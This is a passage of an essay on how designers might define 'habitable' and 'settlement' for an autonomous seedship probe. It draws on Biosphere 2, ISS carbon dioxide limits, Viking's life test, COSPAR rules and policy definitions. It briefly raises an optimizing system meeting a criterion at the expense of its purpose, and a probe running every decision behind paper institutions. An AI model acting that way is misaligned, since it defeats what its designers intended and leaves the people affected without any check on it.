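In Biosphere 2, oxygen fell by an average of about 0.014 percentage points a day. If processes inside change the concentration at a constant rate $f$ (here $-0.014$) and a fraction $r$ of the air is exchanged with the outside each day, the concentration settles at $C_a+f/r$, where $C_a$ is the outside concentration. With a leak of 1% a day, oxygen would have levelled off at about 19.5%, and with a leak of 10% a day at about 20.8%, close to normal. The fresh air leaking in would have hidden the oxygen loss.

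Other tests had leaked too much air to reveal the oxygen loss. The builders' own test module was much tighter, leaking as little as 24% of its air a year, but its trials with people were too short. At Biosphere 2's average rate, oxygen would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points in 21 days.

Before a second crew entered in March 1994, the operators sealed the concrete, according to a brief popular account, 1440's *Exposed concrete led to oxygen depletion within Biosphere 2*. Allen and his co-authors count the concrete among the factors that designers now know to plan for, along with a build-up of nitrous oxide. On Earth, radiation in the stratosphere breaks that gas down, but Biosphere 2 had no stratosphere. Its designers had overlooked both the concrete's role as a sink and the lack of a sink for nitrous oxide.

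### Carbon dioxide and eyesight on the space station

MacCallum was not worried by the 3,500 ppm of carbon dioxide he was breathing. He noted that levels of 5,000 to 8,000 ppm were common on submarines and the space shuttle, and that health problems seemed to begin at about 9,000 to 11,000 ppm. NASA similarly allowed up to 5.3 mmHg, or about 7,000 ppm at sea-level pressure, for a stay of 180 days.

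That limit was based on exposures on the ground. The National Research Council's *B3 Carbon Dioxide* (1996) reviews the evidence, including a 1935 experiment in which six volunteers felt discomfort after breathing 6% carbon dioxide for about twenty minutes. It also cites reports of tremor after several hours at the same level. Since 6% is more than eight times the 180-day limit, the limit appeared to have a wide safety margin.

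Astronauts on the International Space Station began reporting symptoms at carbon dioxide levels well below the limit. The evidence was anecdotal at first. *Assessing the Health and Performance Risks of Reduced Carbon Dioxide Exposures* describes how a NASA team matched headaches that crew members had mentioned in private medical conferences with carbon dioxide readings from around the same times. A later analysis of data from 2001 to 2012, led by the flight surgeon Jennifer Law, found that the odds of a headache doubled with each additional 1 mmHg of carbon dioxide (ISHN, 2014). If that relationship is causal and holds over the whole range, lowering the level from 5.3 to 3 mmHg would divide the odds by $2^{2.3}$, or about five.

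NASA's current carbon dioxide limit of 3 mmHg was a compromise between the crews' symptoms and what the station's equipment could achieve, and some astronauts have reported fatigue at levels as low as 2.3 mmHg. NASA's *Spacecraft Maximum Allowable Concentrations for Airborne Contaminants* records that the agency deleted carbon dioxide from its table of exposure limits because the gas "does not fit" that approach. NASA now manages the gas according to the health and performance problems it expects at each level.

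Carbon dioxide may not be the only cause. Weightlessness moves body fluids towards the head, and NASA's technical brief on carbon dioxide links some of the same symptoms to this shift and to a possible rise in pressure inside the skull. The brief also cites recent ground studies in which carbon dioxide at levels like the station's did not impair the thinking of astronaut-like volunteers. Carbon dioxide widens blood vessels in the brain, so a dose that is harmless on Earth could plausibly add to a problem that weightlessness has already created.

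#### The effect of gravity

Stronger evidence for an effect of gravity came from astronauts' eyes. Mader, Gibson and colleagues (2011), in *Optic Disc Edema, Globe Flattening, Choroidal Folds, and Hyperopic Shifts*, examined seven astronauts who had spent about six months in space. Five had a swollen optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye. Five had a flattened eyeball, five had folds in the layer behind the retina, and six had a thickened layer of nerve fibres. The paper also used answers from about 300 astronauts to questions about their vision.

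NASA had known for over four decades that spaceflight could affect eyesight, but the changes were long thought to be small and temporary, according to The Ophthalmologist's *VIIP*. Mader and colleagues suggested that prolonged weightlessness had caused the changes by moving fluid towards the head. Seven people are too few to settle this hypothesis, but no one would have predicted such damage from limits on air, temperature or noise.

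A small model shows why ground experiments could not have warned NASA. Suppose the severity of a symptom, $h$, depends on carbon dioxide $c$ and gravity $g$, with $g=1$ on Earth:

$$h=\alpha+\beta c+\gamma g+\delta cg$$

Experiments on Earth always have $g=1$, so they measure

$$h=(\alpha+\gamma)+(\beta+\delta)c$$

Trials on the ground can determine the two sums in brackets very accurately, but they can't separate $\alpha$ from $\gamma$, or $\beta$ from $\delta$. In orbit, where $g$ is effectively 0, the relationship is $h=\alpha+\beta c$. A thousand more ground trials would make the sums more accurate but still wouldn't let a researcher predict this line. In terms of a viability function, the ground data cover only one value of $g$, a variable that nobody had included.

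NASA could lower the station's carbon dioxide limit but can't give it Earth's gravity. Researchers follow the condition, now called spaceflight-associated neuro-ocular syndrome, by imaging astronauts' eyes during six-month missions and for up to a year after they return. On a planet with a third of Earth's gravity, the effect could be weaker, absent or different. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon.

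### A positive test for life on Mars

A colonization system that looked for living things instead of defining "habitable" would still need a criterion for life, such as the one NASA used on Mars in 1976.

The two Viking landers, about 4,000 miles apart on Mars, each ran the Labeled Release experiment, which added a few drops of nutrients to a soil sample. The nutrients contained radioactive carbon, so any microbes that ate them would give off radioactive gas. Each lander also ran a control, using soil it had first heated to kill anything living in it. The result would count as positive if the fresh soil released radioactive gas and the heated soil did not.

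Viking's search rested on three assumptions: any life on Mars would include microbes, their chemistry would be based on carbon, and that chemistry would work in water. These were sensible guesses from life on Earth, but they only concern whether the test would detect Martian life, not what else could produce the same result.

Both Viking landers got a positive response from the Labeled Release experiment. In *Modern myths of Mars*, Gilbert Levin counts nine tests that together showed something active in the soil that heating suppressed. Levin led the experiment, so he has an interest in the claim that it met the criteria set before the mission. But his critics mostly accept the readings and object to the conclusion.

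They had a strong reason to object, because another Viking instrument found no significant amount of organic molecules in the soil, though it could detect them at a few parts per billion. It is hard to see how microbes could live there without leaving organic matter. Most of the scientists involved concluded that a reactive chemical in the soil had broken down the nutrients and released the gas.

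After seeing the result, the scientists had in effect added a requirement that a positive Labeled Release test be accompanied by organic molecules. But in 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found perchlorate on Mars, a salt that can destroy organic compounds and is especially reactive when hot. Viking's instrument heated its samples to analyse them. In *Did the Viking missions discover life on Mars 50 years ago?*, the chemist Steven Benner argues that perchlorate explains why Viking detected no organics. The discovery of perchlorate weakens the main argument against life, though it also confirms that the soil contains an oxidant.

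Levin and Patricia Straat, who was co-experimenter, maintain in *The Case for Extant Life on Mars and Its Possible Detection* (2016) that the experiment found microbes. Some results fit their view. Heating the soil to only about 50 °C for three hours reduced the response, and soil that had sat in the lander at 10 to 26 °C for about 141 Martian days gave no response. A sample from under a rock reacted as strongly as exposed soil, which is hard to explain if the response came from a chemical that needs sunlight to form. Still, an unstable chemical might also survive under a rock and decay in storage. Most scientists doubt the biological interpretation, but according to Scientific American's *Looking for Life on Mars*, the question has never been fully settled.

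#### How much a positive result should count

Bayes' rule separates the part of the question that Viking's designers could study from the part they could not. If $L$ means that the soil contains life and $+$ means a positive test, then

$$\frac{P(L\mid +)}{P(\neg L\mid +)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\neg L)}\times\frac{P(+\mid L)}{P(+\mid \neg L)}$$

Suppose a scientist gives life on Mars a 1% chance before the mission and is sure that living soil would pass the test. If lifeless soil has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, a positive result raises the probability of life to about 99%. If there is a 50% chance that the soil contains a chemical that would pass the test, the same result raises it only to about 2%. The two calculations differ only in $P(+\mid\neg L)$, the probability that lifeless soil passes, which depends on the chemistry of Martian soil. Nobody knew enough about that chemistry in 1976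 to estimate it.

Repeating the test also does little to show whether a positive result comes from life or chemistry. Nine tests make an instrument fault less likely, but a chemical present across the planet would produce a positive result at every site, as would a widespread microbe. Distinguishing between them would take a different kind of measurement, such as the search for organic molecules, and perchlorate could interfere with that too.

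### The moving limits of "Special Regions"

Mars also has a criterion that its users expected to revise. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which maintains the international policy on contamination of other worlds, wants to keep Earth's microbes away from places on Mars where they could grow. Images that an orbiter took in the late 1990s and early 2000s suggested that water might have flowed recently in Martian gullies, so some parts of the planet seemed riskier than others.

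In 2002 COSPAR created a category for spacecraft entering a "Special Region". According to the National Academies' *Planetary Protection and Mars Special Regions*, the term originally meant a zone where terrestrial organisms "are likely to propagate", or one with a high potential for Martian life. COSPAR later adopted a broader definition, which refers to places where terrestrial organisms "may be able to replicate".

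To decide whether a region is special, planners use two numbers that they can model or measure from space: temperature and water activity. Water activity indicates how much of the water in a material is available to organisms, on a scale from 0 to 1, where pure water is 1. A region is special only if it is warm enough and wet enough at the same time. *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment* (Doran and Olson-Francis) lists the values that successive reviews reached. The "record" is the lowest value at which scientists thought a microbe could replicate at the time of each review, and the limit adds a safety margin.

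| Review | Temperature record (°C) | Temperature limit (°C) | Water-activity record | Water-activity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Mars advisory group, 2006 | −15 | −20 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| COSPAR colloquium, 2010 | −15 | −25 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Mars advisory group, 2014 | −18 | −23 | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| US and European review, 2015 | −18 | −25 | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| COSPAR colloquium, 2015 | −18 | −28 | 0.605 | 0.5 |

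Between 2006 and 2015 the temperature limit fell by 8 degrees. The record fell by only 3, and a wider margin accounted for the other 5. So the experts had learned about new microbes and also allowed more for what they might not know. A committee of the US National Research Council had gone further in 2006 and treated all of Mars as special.

Using temperature and water activity as criteria was less controversial than the limits set for them. The National Academies' *Review of the MEPAG Report on Mars Special Regions* (2015) concluded that both measures were still appropriate. COSPAR's policy of 7 November 2025 keeps the limits at −28 °C for temperature and 0.5 for water activity.

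The lowest water activity known to support life fell to 0.585 in 2017. In 2026, Raghavendra, Zorzano and Martin-Torres reported that DNA had accumulated in simulated Martian soil at a water activity of 0.34, possibly because microbes were replicating. DNA accumulation is only indirect evidence of replication, and one study is not enough to change a policy. But if others confirm replication at that level, the policy limit, which was meant to be safely below the range of all known life, was set too high. The practical effect on Mars may be small, since Raghavendra and colleagues also note that temperature and water activity are never both high enough there at the same place and time today.

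Revisions like these tend to go one way. If $T_i$ is the lowest temperature at which organism $i$ can replicate, the record after testing $n$ organisms is

$$m_n=\min(T_1,\dots,T_n)$$

As more organisms are tested, the lowest recorded value can only fall or stay the same, unless somebody finds an error in an earlier result. The recorded value is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, and the safety margin is an estimate of how far below it the true minimum might be.

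The margin also depends on which mistake the users most want to avoid. COSPAR would rather protect lifeless ground than contaminate ground that has life, so it extends the range beyond what known microbes tolerate. A Founder probe choosing a site for children should stay well inside the range that people are known to tolerate. If its designers copied COSPAR's numbers because they came from an official policy, the added margin would make their criterion less safe.

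COSPAR's panel is now discussing whether to bring back a probability-based method for Mars, partly to accommodate crewed missions, which can't be sterilized. Doran and Olson-Francis report no consensus so far.

### Four mechanisms, and who noticed them

The four cases failed for different reasons, and a designer would need a different check for each.

| Mechanism | Case | Would repeating the same test have exposed it? | What exposed it |
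|---|---|---|---|
| A sink missing from the model | Oxygen in Biosphere 2 | Yes, with a tight seal and enough time | The measured oxygen, then accounts that did not balance |
| A constant that became a variable | Gravity on the space station | No, not on Earth | Symptoms and eye examinations |
| A test with a second possible cause | Labeled Release on Mars | No | A different instrument |
| A threshold tied to current knowledge | Special Regions | No, but testing more organisms could | New results in microbiology |

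An unmodelled sink is probably the easiest failure for a machine to detect. The machine can add up what enters and leaves each part of a habitat and raise an alarm when the totals don't match, even if it can't locate the missing material. In Biosphere 2, comparing the oxygen lost with the carbon dioxide gained would have shown a discrepancy long before anyone suspected that the concrete was absorbing carbon dioxide.

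For the other mechanisms, the designers would have to send information beyond the criterion itself. They could list the conditions that stayed constant in all the evidence behind it, such as gravity, so that the probe could check whether they still held. They could list other known causes of a positive result, though this would not have helped Viking, because nobody had yet found perchlorate on Mars. They could also record when and from which organisms they derived each limit, so that a probe that had travelled for centuries would at least have a record of how old its limits were.

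Some failures fit more than one row of the table. NASA's carbon dioxide limit was wrong partly because of weightlessness and partly, perhaps, because the ground studies had missed milder effects. The four cases may also not cover every mechanism. For example, nobody in them was trying to satisfy a criterion at the expense of its purpose, which is a separate danger with systems that optimize.

In every case, people could use evidence beyond the criterion. The Biosphere 2 crew felt ill, and doctors outside could order more oxygen. Astronauts told their flight surgeons about headaches they had no reason to expect from the carbon dioxide limit. The Viking scientists compared results from different instruments and refused to accept a result they had agreed would count as evidence of life. COSPAR's reviewers read new papers and changed the numbers.

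The people who overruled the criterion may have been wrong. If Levin and Straat are right, it worked in 1976. But the people who overruled it left the data and their reasons for others to examine, and the argument is still going on fifty years later. Nobody would be there to challenge a Founder probe's decision, and the first residents would be infants, who can't report symptoms such as headaches.

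## How "settlement" has been defined

Most definitions of "habitable" come from astronomers, while those of "settlement" come from urban planners, legislators and people who campaign for living in space. Nobody has been able to test the definitions of "settlement" on a real case off Earth, because nobody has yet built anything there that most people would call a settlement.

### The definitions in use

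In 1976 governments met in Vancouver for a United Nations conference on human settlements, mainly to discuss housing, land and fast-growing cities. The United Nations' *Report of Habitat* (1976) contains the declaration they adopted. The declaration does not include the phrase "the totality of the human community", although reference works often credit it with defining settlements that way. Its closest approach to a definition is a guideline that a settlement is "more than a grouping of people, shelter and work places", but it does not specify what else a settlement must have.

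The United Nations' *The Vancouver Action Plan* (1976), from the same conference, lists shelter, infrastructure and services as the components of a settlement. Services are whatever a community needs to function "as a social body", such as education, health care, culture and recreation. A settlement doesn't have to be permanent. The conference's recommendations include construction and emergency camps as "temporary settlements", with a warning that these often outlast their original purpose.

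The International Astronautical Federation, an umbrella body for space organisations, gives working definitions in *Space Habitats Committee (2024-2027)*. A habitat is one or more pressurized volumes where humans live and work, including the life support. A settlement is a group of "permanently inhabited habitats" that are near each other and may be connected. Power plants, greenhouses and roads count as infrastructure.

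An American bill, H.R. 4752, took an economic approach. It defined a space settlement as a community of humans beyond Earth's atmosphere that can economically sustain its population through a "neutral or positive balance of trade" and can expand its living space as the community needs and wants and as international law permits. The National Space Society reprinted this definition in *The Space Exploration, Development, and Settlement Act of 2016*, which urged its supporters to back the bill. The definition never became law. The bill's record from the U.S. Congress (2016) ends with its referral to a subcommittee that September.

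The most detailed definition is in Dale Skran's 2019 article for the National Space Society. He defines a space settlement as a habitation where families live permanently and whose commercial activity lets it grow, with the goal of becoming economically and biologically self-sustaining as part of a larger network of settlements. He rejects the idea that a "magic number" of residents makes a place a settlement, because a base with thousands of soldiers would still be a base.

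The Beyond Earth Institute, a think tank, prefers the term "communities beyond Earth", partly because "settlement" has unwelcome associations. It defines such a community as a group of people building, sustaining and growing an "economically vibrant self-governing society" off the planet. Skran, in *SPACE BASICS* (2020), objected that a group of lunar miners with no children could meet this definition, but he liked the idea of self-government and added it to his own definition.

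| Definition | Residents | Permanence | Economy and growth | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1976 | People | Not required | None stated | Shelter, infrastructure, services |
| IAF | Humans | Permanently inhabited | None stated | Several habitats near each other |
| H.R. 4752, 2016 | A community of humans | Not mentioned | Balanced trade or a surplus; able to expand | Expansion within international law |
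| Skran, 2019 | Families | Families live there permanently | Commerce that allows growth | Goal of self-sufficiency within a network |
| Beyond Earth Institute | A group of people | "Sustaining" a society | Economically vibrant and growing | Self-government |
| Skran, 2020 | People, including families with children | As in 2019 | As in 2019 | As in 2019, plus self-government |

All six definitions require people or humans, and none covers residents engineered for the planet or existing only as software. Several of the other conditions concern something besides the present state of the place, such as what a community is able to do (H.R. 4752) or what it is trying to become (Skran).

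### What "permanent" means

Recent American policy uses "permanent" for places that Skran would not call settlements. An executive order of December 2025 calls for the first parts of a "permanent lunar outpost" by 2030, as quoted by David in *US lawmakers call for a permanent moon base. Will it ever happen?* In March 2026, a Senate committee approved a bill that would have NASA build a permanently crewed Moon base, according to *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026).

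A White House proclamation, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (November 2026), declared the solar system open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens". Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*, described it as stating American aspirations to settle the solar system and beyond. But a permanent presence need not be a settlement. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, calls NASA's planned Moon base an outpost because the government will own it and staff it with employees on rotation.

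The disagreement is partly about what has to be permanent. Let $R(p,t)$ mean that person $p$ lives at the site at time $t$. A site is continuously occupied if

$$\forall t\;\exists p\;R(p,t)$$

so that somebody is there at every moment, though not necessarily the same person. A crew on rotation can achieve this. Skran wants individual people to stay, which requires that most residents who are there at time $t$ remain there for the rest of their lives. The IAF's phrase "permanently inhabited" could mean either. Under the weaker reading, a Moon base with two neighbouring habitats and a rotating crew is a settlement.

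No one can confirm either version in advance, because the site has only a finite history at any date. Skran therefore requires that the founders intend the place to be permanent, whether or not it lasts.

### Trying the definitions on known places

Skran tests his idea of a settlement on several real places, and a reader of his essay suggested another. The table applies four of the definitions to these places, treating those on Earth as if they were on another world.

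| Place | IAF | H.R. 4752 | Skran, 2019 | Beyond Earth Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Army base | Yes | No | No | No |
| Esperanza Base, Antarctica | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| Petra at its height | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Petra in decline, still inhabited | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retirement community | Yes | No | No | Probably |

It is unclear whether the space station is a settlement under the IAF's definition, because a habitat can have more than one pressurized volume. The whole station could count as one habitat rather than a group, or each module could count as a habitat, which would make the station a connected and always occupied group of them. Skran would still consider it a scientific outpost even if governments maintained it forever. He excludes army bases and most Antarctic stations for a similar reason: families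 don't live there, children aren't born there, and nobody is buried there.

Esperanza is harder to classify, because families live at this Argentine base all year. Skran says that it mainly supports tourism and may even cover its own costs. If he is right about its income, the base might pass the trade test in H.R. 4752, because tourism would count as an export of services. He concedes that it is "arguably a settlement", but doesn't think it is what space advocates have in mind, since it could not survive without tourists and large imports of supplies. Because Esperanza still meets the simpler definition, he adds the requirement that settlements be on a path towards independence from Earth.

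Skran uses Petra, an ancient trading city in Jordan that emptied slowly after trade routes moved, to show that a place can fail and still have been a settlement. But his final definition requires commerce that enables growth, which a city in decline no longer has. Under H.R. 4752, a town could also stop being a settlement in the year its imports exceeded its exports, even if everyone still lived there.

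Skran replied in 2020 that he was describing a "desirable exemplar", the kind of settlement that advocates want, and not writing a dictionary entry. A settlement with a shrinking population is still a settlement, and a group of slave miners on Jupiter's moon Europa might be one too, "in some technical sense". His definition therefore works as a statement of aims, but anyone programming a probe still has to choose between the exemplar and the dictionary sense. Under the dictionary sense, the slave miners would count as success. The exemplar is closer to what the designers want, but it would exclude declining towns that are plainly settlements.

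The retirement community example comes from a commenter on Skran's 2019 essay, who imagines a space version of the Sun Cities, large American developments for older people. He argues that the first private settlers will probably be old because it takes years to save enough money to go. They could have sold their homes on Earth, elected a government and written a constitution, but have no children there and live on savings. If a thousand of them bought $50 million of supplies a year and exported $5 million of goods, they would run an annual trade deficit of $45 million, even if their pensions easily covered it.

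The commenter thinks everyone would call this a settlement, whatever the longer definitions require. That seems right about ordinary usage. But Skran's reason for requiring children still holds, because a community without them needs an endless supply of immigrants, and a colony around another star has none. The commenter also notes that requiring reproduction favours rotating habitats in open space, which can provide Earth-like gravity. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in the weaker gravity of the Moon or Mars.

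### Trade and law around another star

Suppose a Founder probe has raised a healthy, growing population around another star, and now applies H.R. 4752 to it. If $X$ is the value of a community's exports and $M$ the value of its imports, its balance of trade is

$$B=X-M$$

and the bill requires $B\geq 0$. A colony with no trading partner has $X=M=0$, so its balance is exactly neutral. On this reading it passes the trade condition automatically, and the condition tells the probe nothing.

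But the bill requires a community to sustain its population *through* its balance of trade. A colony that grows its own food and makes its own tools sustains itself without trade, so on a stricter reading it can never qualify. If the probe's machinery and embryos count as imports from Earth, the colony also begins with a trade deficit and has no practical way to ship anything back.

A colony might transmit scientific data and receive designs in return years later. To work out the balance, the probe would need prices for both, and there may be no market to set them.

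Starting more colonies does not fix the definition. Let $B_i$ be the balance of colony $i$ in a group that trades only among its members. Each export from one colony is an import to another, so if they all use the same prices,

$$\sum_i B_i=0$$

If any colony has a trade surplus, at least one other must have a deficit, so all of them can qualify as settlements only if every balance is exactly zero. This problem doesn't arise near Earth, because Earth can buy more from the settlements than it sells to them. The drafters could leave the buyer out of the definition because they took Earth's presence for granted.

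The bill's drafters apparently wanted a settlement to support itself financially rather than depend on subsidies. For an isolated colony, the ability to make and repair everything its people need would match that aim more closely. But that is a different test, and the probe could derive it from the bill only by inferring why the drafters had mentioned trade.

The clause on international law has similar gaps. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating celestial bodies, and its text isn't limited to the solar system. Salter suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with existing law than public ones. A probe could carry a copy of the treaty, but after a voyage of centuries it couldn't determine whether the treaty, or the countries that signed it, still existed. If no law applies, one reader could conclude that everything is permitted and another that the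 condition can't be evaluated. The Vancouver conference separated legality from the definition of a settlement, and its declaration uses the word even for settlements in territory occupied by force, which it condemns as illegal.

The first colony in a system also cannot belong to Skran's network at first, since there are no other colonies to join. He avoids a contradiction by making membership part of the colony's goal. His minimum population raises a different difficulty. He cites a common suggestion that long-term expansion needs the genetic variety of about 600 people, with several thousand being safer, and expects technology to lower the number. But a seedship might carry most of that variety in frozen embryos while only a dozen children are alive.

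### Who intends the colony to last?

When the same people plan a town, move there and live in it, nobody has to ask whose intention makes it permanent. The question arises with a seedship because it separates these roles.

The designers intended a permanent colony. If their intention is enough, the condition is met before launch and stays met whatever happens on the planet, possibly centuries after the designers have died. It therefore could not help the probe distinguish a lasting colony from a temporary shelter.

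The probe has a stored goal of founding a permanent settlement, which may or may not count as an intention. If it does, the probe can confirm that it meets the condition by checking its own memory, so the condition is useless as a test of its success.

Earlier in his 2019 essay, Skran describes a settlement as people who move somewhere "to take up permanent residence there". Children born from a ship's embryos never made such a move. As infants they have no plans about where to live, so the probe would have to raise them for perhaps twenty years before it could find out whether they intend to stay.

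People born in a colony around another star might have nowhere else to go, even as adults. People born in a town on Earth didn't choose it either, but many of them can leave, so if the town keeps its population, that is some evidence that people are willing to live there. Petra, for example, lost its population when it no longer offered a good living. The colony would keep its residents whether they liked it or not, so counting them wouldn't show whether they were willing to live there. The probe could ask if they intend to stay, but that question makes little sense for people who have no ship.

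### Why a survey of the site is not enough

Two domes on the same planet could have equal numbers of adults and children, identical rooms and equal stores of food. In one, the residents might own their homes, elect a council and expect their grandchildren to live there. In the other, they might be employees on a five-year posting with their families, under a manager appointed from elsewhere. Only the first would fit Skran's definition. Yet instruments that measured the buildings, air and bodies would return the same data $D$ for both, so any success criterion computed from $D$ alone would give the same result for both.

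The difference lies in institutions, meaning the rules and roles that people recognise and act on. Ownership, employment, citizenship and elected office all depend on them. Trade does too, because handing over a sack of grain could be a sale, a gift or a tax. Some of the services on the United Nations list, such as education, also depend on institutions, so counting classrooms isn't enough to establish that a place has schools.

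Institutions leave physical traces. Contracts are written down, and the employees will go home when their five years are up. A probe that could read documents, talk to residents and watch them for decades would have good evidence about which dome was which. Unlike measuring pressure, though, this would require the probe to understand what makes a document a contract and to work out whether people treat it as binding. Some of the relevant facts, such as who appointed the manager, might also lie on another world.

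Skran's use of the word "families" shows how closely the two kinds of condition can mix. He says that he means no particular family structure and uses the word mainly because a settlement needs children. A commenter on his 2020 essay imagines settlements without families, where children are raised communally or gestated "in glass jars". The first generation from a seedship would come close to this. A medical scan could establish whether the children were healthy and whether they were related to one another, but not whether they and the androids raising them were a family.

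In a Founder colony, the machine would also create the institutions it was supposed to find. Before any child could speak, the machine could draft a constitution, register every infant as a citizen and record each one as the owner of a house. The colony would then have all the paperwork of a self-governing society, but the machine would make every decision. Skran calls a settlement without self-government a "space colony", an extension of some ruler on Earth, but no ruler on Earth could govern this one.

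## Physical conditions or people as the test of success

The designers of a Founder probe could write its success criterion in two ways. A physical-parameter definition lists conditions that instruments can measure, as the liquid-water rule does for "habitable". A human-referring definition mentions the people the mission is for, as Skran's does for "settlement". Designers could use either kind of definition for either term. For example, they could define a settlement by its air and floor space, or a habitable place as one where people would want to live.

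### Two orders and six cases

An order that defines success by physical conditions might require the probe to find or build a place that meets all of the following. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any agency's standard.

- Total pressure: 0.6 to 1.1 bar
- Partial pressure of oxygen: 140 to 180 mmHg
- Temperature: 5 to 30 °C
- Radiation dose: no more than 20 millisieverts a year
- Gravity: 0.9 to 1.1 times Earth's

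The gravity range is narrow because nobody knows whether children would grow up healthy in anything much weaker.

A definition based on people could be "people live here, raise children and would choose to stay". The first two conditions concern what people do, while the third concerns what they would do if they had a choice, which they may never have around another star. Skran quotes a similar definition from Al Globus, another settlement advocate: "places for people to live out their lives and raise children".

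The table applies both orders to six cases. The last column is a guess at what the designers would answer if somebody could ask them.

| Case | List of ranges | "People live here..." | The designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed lava tube on an airless world | Fails outdoors; inside, may pass on everything except gravity | Passes if families live there and would stay | Yes, if the children are healthy |
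| Planet with an unlisted slow toxin | Passes | Passes until people fall ill or find out | No |
| Colonists altered to suit a site outside the ranges | Fails | Passes if they count as people | Disputed |
| Digital persons | Depends on air they don't breathe | Passes if they count as people and can raise children | Disputed |
| Finished habitat with no inhabitants | Passes | Fails | Not yet |
| Population shaped to approve of a bad life in good air | Passes | Passes | No |

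A lava tube is a tunnel left behind when molten rock drains away. A probe could seal one, fill it with air and heat it, and the rock overhead would block most of the radiation. But the probe could not change the gravity, which on a world like the Moon is a sixth of Earth's. The tube would fail the list of physical conditions for that reason, even if children could have grown up healthy there. Under the human-referring order, whether the tube succeeds remains undecided until families have lived in it.

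The probe can check the five ranges before it thaws any embryos. But to find out whether people live somewhere, raise children and want to stay, it has to create them first, and it can't undo that if they don't. A probe that tests only the ranges could stop work at a finished habitat with nobody in it. Even Globus's wording might allow this, since an empty town is still a place *for* people.

The planet with the toxin passes the list on every day of the mission, because the list doesn't mention toxins. The human-referring order does better, but slowly. Suppose people take in the poison with their food at a constant rate $k$, and their bodies clear it at a rate $\lambda$. The amount in the body after $t$ years is

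$$b(t)=\frac{k}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

If the body takes 15 years to clear half of what it holds, the amount reaches 60% of its final level after 20 years and 80% after about 35. If symptoms begin at 80%, an inspection after 20 years would find healthy young adults who wanted to stay, some with healthy babies. The colony would pass, but its oldest members would start to fall ill about 15 years later.

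The toxin is an omitted variable, a condition that matters to the goal but is missing from the definition. An omitted variable never changes the verdict under the list, but it can eventually do so under the human-referring order if it stops people from living there or raising children, even though nobody thought of it in advance. The human-referring order then detects the problem through harm to the residents.

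Some omitted variables change after the landing. Hein and Baxter point out that stronger radiation from the star could alter how a colony's microbes evolve, so that they eventually no longer support human life. A probe that added microbes to its list but checked them only on arrival would not detect this change.

### Altered and digital colonists

The science-fiction writer James Blish coined the word "pantropy" in the 1950s for altering people before conception so that they can survive somewhere very unlike Earth. Hein and Baxter give the economic argument for it, that changing people should cost less than changing worlds. In 1960 Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined the word "cyborg", made the related argument that altering the body would be "more logical" than providing an Earth-like environment in space, according to Gizmodo.

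The list of physical ranges can't account for changes to the human body. A site at 0.3 bar fails no matter who lives there. Designers could write new ranges for the altered body, but nobody would have lived in that body yet, so the ranges would come from a model instead of experience.

People disagree about whether anyone should alter colonists. In *A case for the moral duty of specific human germline genetic engineering*, Szocik, MacKay and Mason argue that it could be a duty, because people who know of a lethal danger and how to prevent it are partly responsible if they do nothing. Doctors can already edit genes in some of a patient's cells, but a distant colony might lack the clinics this requires. By contrast, people whose genes were edited when they were embryos could pass the changes on to their children. One candidate is a gene from tardigrades, microscopic animals that tolerate extreme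 conditions. It produces a protein that shields DNA, and human cells with this protein are more resistant to radiation. Szocik and colleagues would judge an edit by comparing the colonists' quality of life with what it would have been without the edit, and they want edits to be reversible.

In *The final frontier*, Szocik and Reiss (2022) consider missions where genetic modification is compulsory, and colonies where only modified people can have children. In such a colony, unmodified people could never meet the condition "raise children", however comfortable they were. Szocik and Reiss think these situations would raise no new kind of ethical issue, because armies, prisons and Antarctic stations already restrict people's autonomy.

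*Modifying the environment or human nature?*, by Balistreri and Umbrello, reviews the main objections to human enhancement. Jürgen Habermas holds that designing a child treats it as an object made for a purpose, and that the child may grow up feeling like a puppet. Michael Sandel fears that enhanced people would need each other less and so lose their humility and sympathy, which could be dangerous in a small colony. Balistreri and Umbrello reply that enhanced people would still fall ill, have accidents and need help. They add that parents can edit an embryo to give a child more opportunities without planning its life, and that in space the edits would only help people survive. That last point is weaker for a seedship, because its designers also chose the planet that makes the edits necessary.

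Francis Fukuyama's objection affects who counts as "people". He argues that a radically altered population would no longer belong to our species, so sending it to another planet would not save humanity from extinction. Balistreri and Umbrello answer that an edit could leave humanity's essential characteristics intact, and that people disagree about what these are. They add that the survival of the species may not matter morally as long as the individuals live well. A thriving colony of altered people would fail the human-referring order if Fukuyama is right, but it could pass if what matters is how well the colonists live.

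A colonist given a gene for radiation resistance would presumably still be human. In Blish's story "Surface Tension", a crashed crew creates microscopic descendants who live in puddles, and whether they count as people is much harder to judge. The order does not specify where between these two cases "people" stops applying.

The alteration could also affect whether the colonists "would choose to stay". Szocik and colleagues raise the possibility that an edit for another planet might prevent someone from readapting to Earth. If the colonists' lungs worked only in the thin local air, they would choose to stay even if life in the colony was miserable, because they would suffocate elsewhere. We could then infer little about the colony from their choice.

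*What Is Space Bioethics?* (Balistreri, 2026) suggests that radical enhancement could change how settlers evaluate their experiences and what they regard as good, and that they might come to see themselves as a separate species. The settlers could then disagree with the designers' definition of "people", whether it included or excluded them.

*Against Human Enhancement as a Default for Space Societies*, a 2020 conference talk, argues that nobody should found a space society that is closed to "baseline" humans, just as it would be wrong to impose medical procedures on disabled people. *Who's Afraid of Little Green Men?*, a conference poster, objects that a settlement open to everyone isn't feasible at first. A seedship has no applicants to turn away, but if its colonists live at 0.3 bar, roughly the pressure on the summit of Everest, unmodified people who arrive later will probably need oxygen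 masks to visit them.

Digital persons would be minds running on computers. Hein and Baxter mention the physicist Frank Tipler's work on whether a probe could carry such minds to other stars. Digital persons would need power, cooling and spare parts, but breathable air would make no difference to them. A computer hall in a vacuum might suit them perfectly, even though it fails the list of physical conditions.

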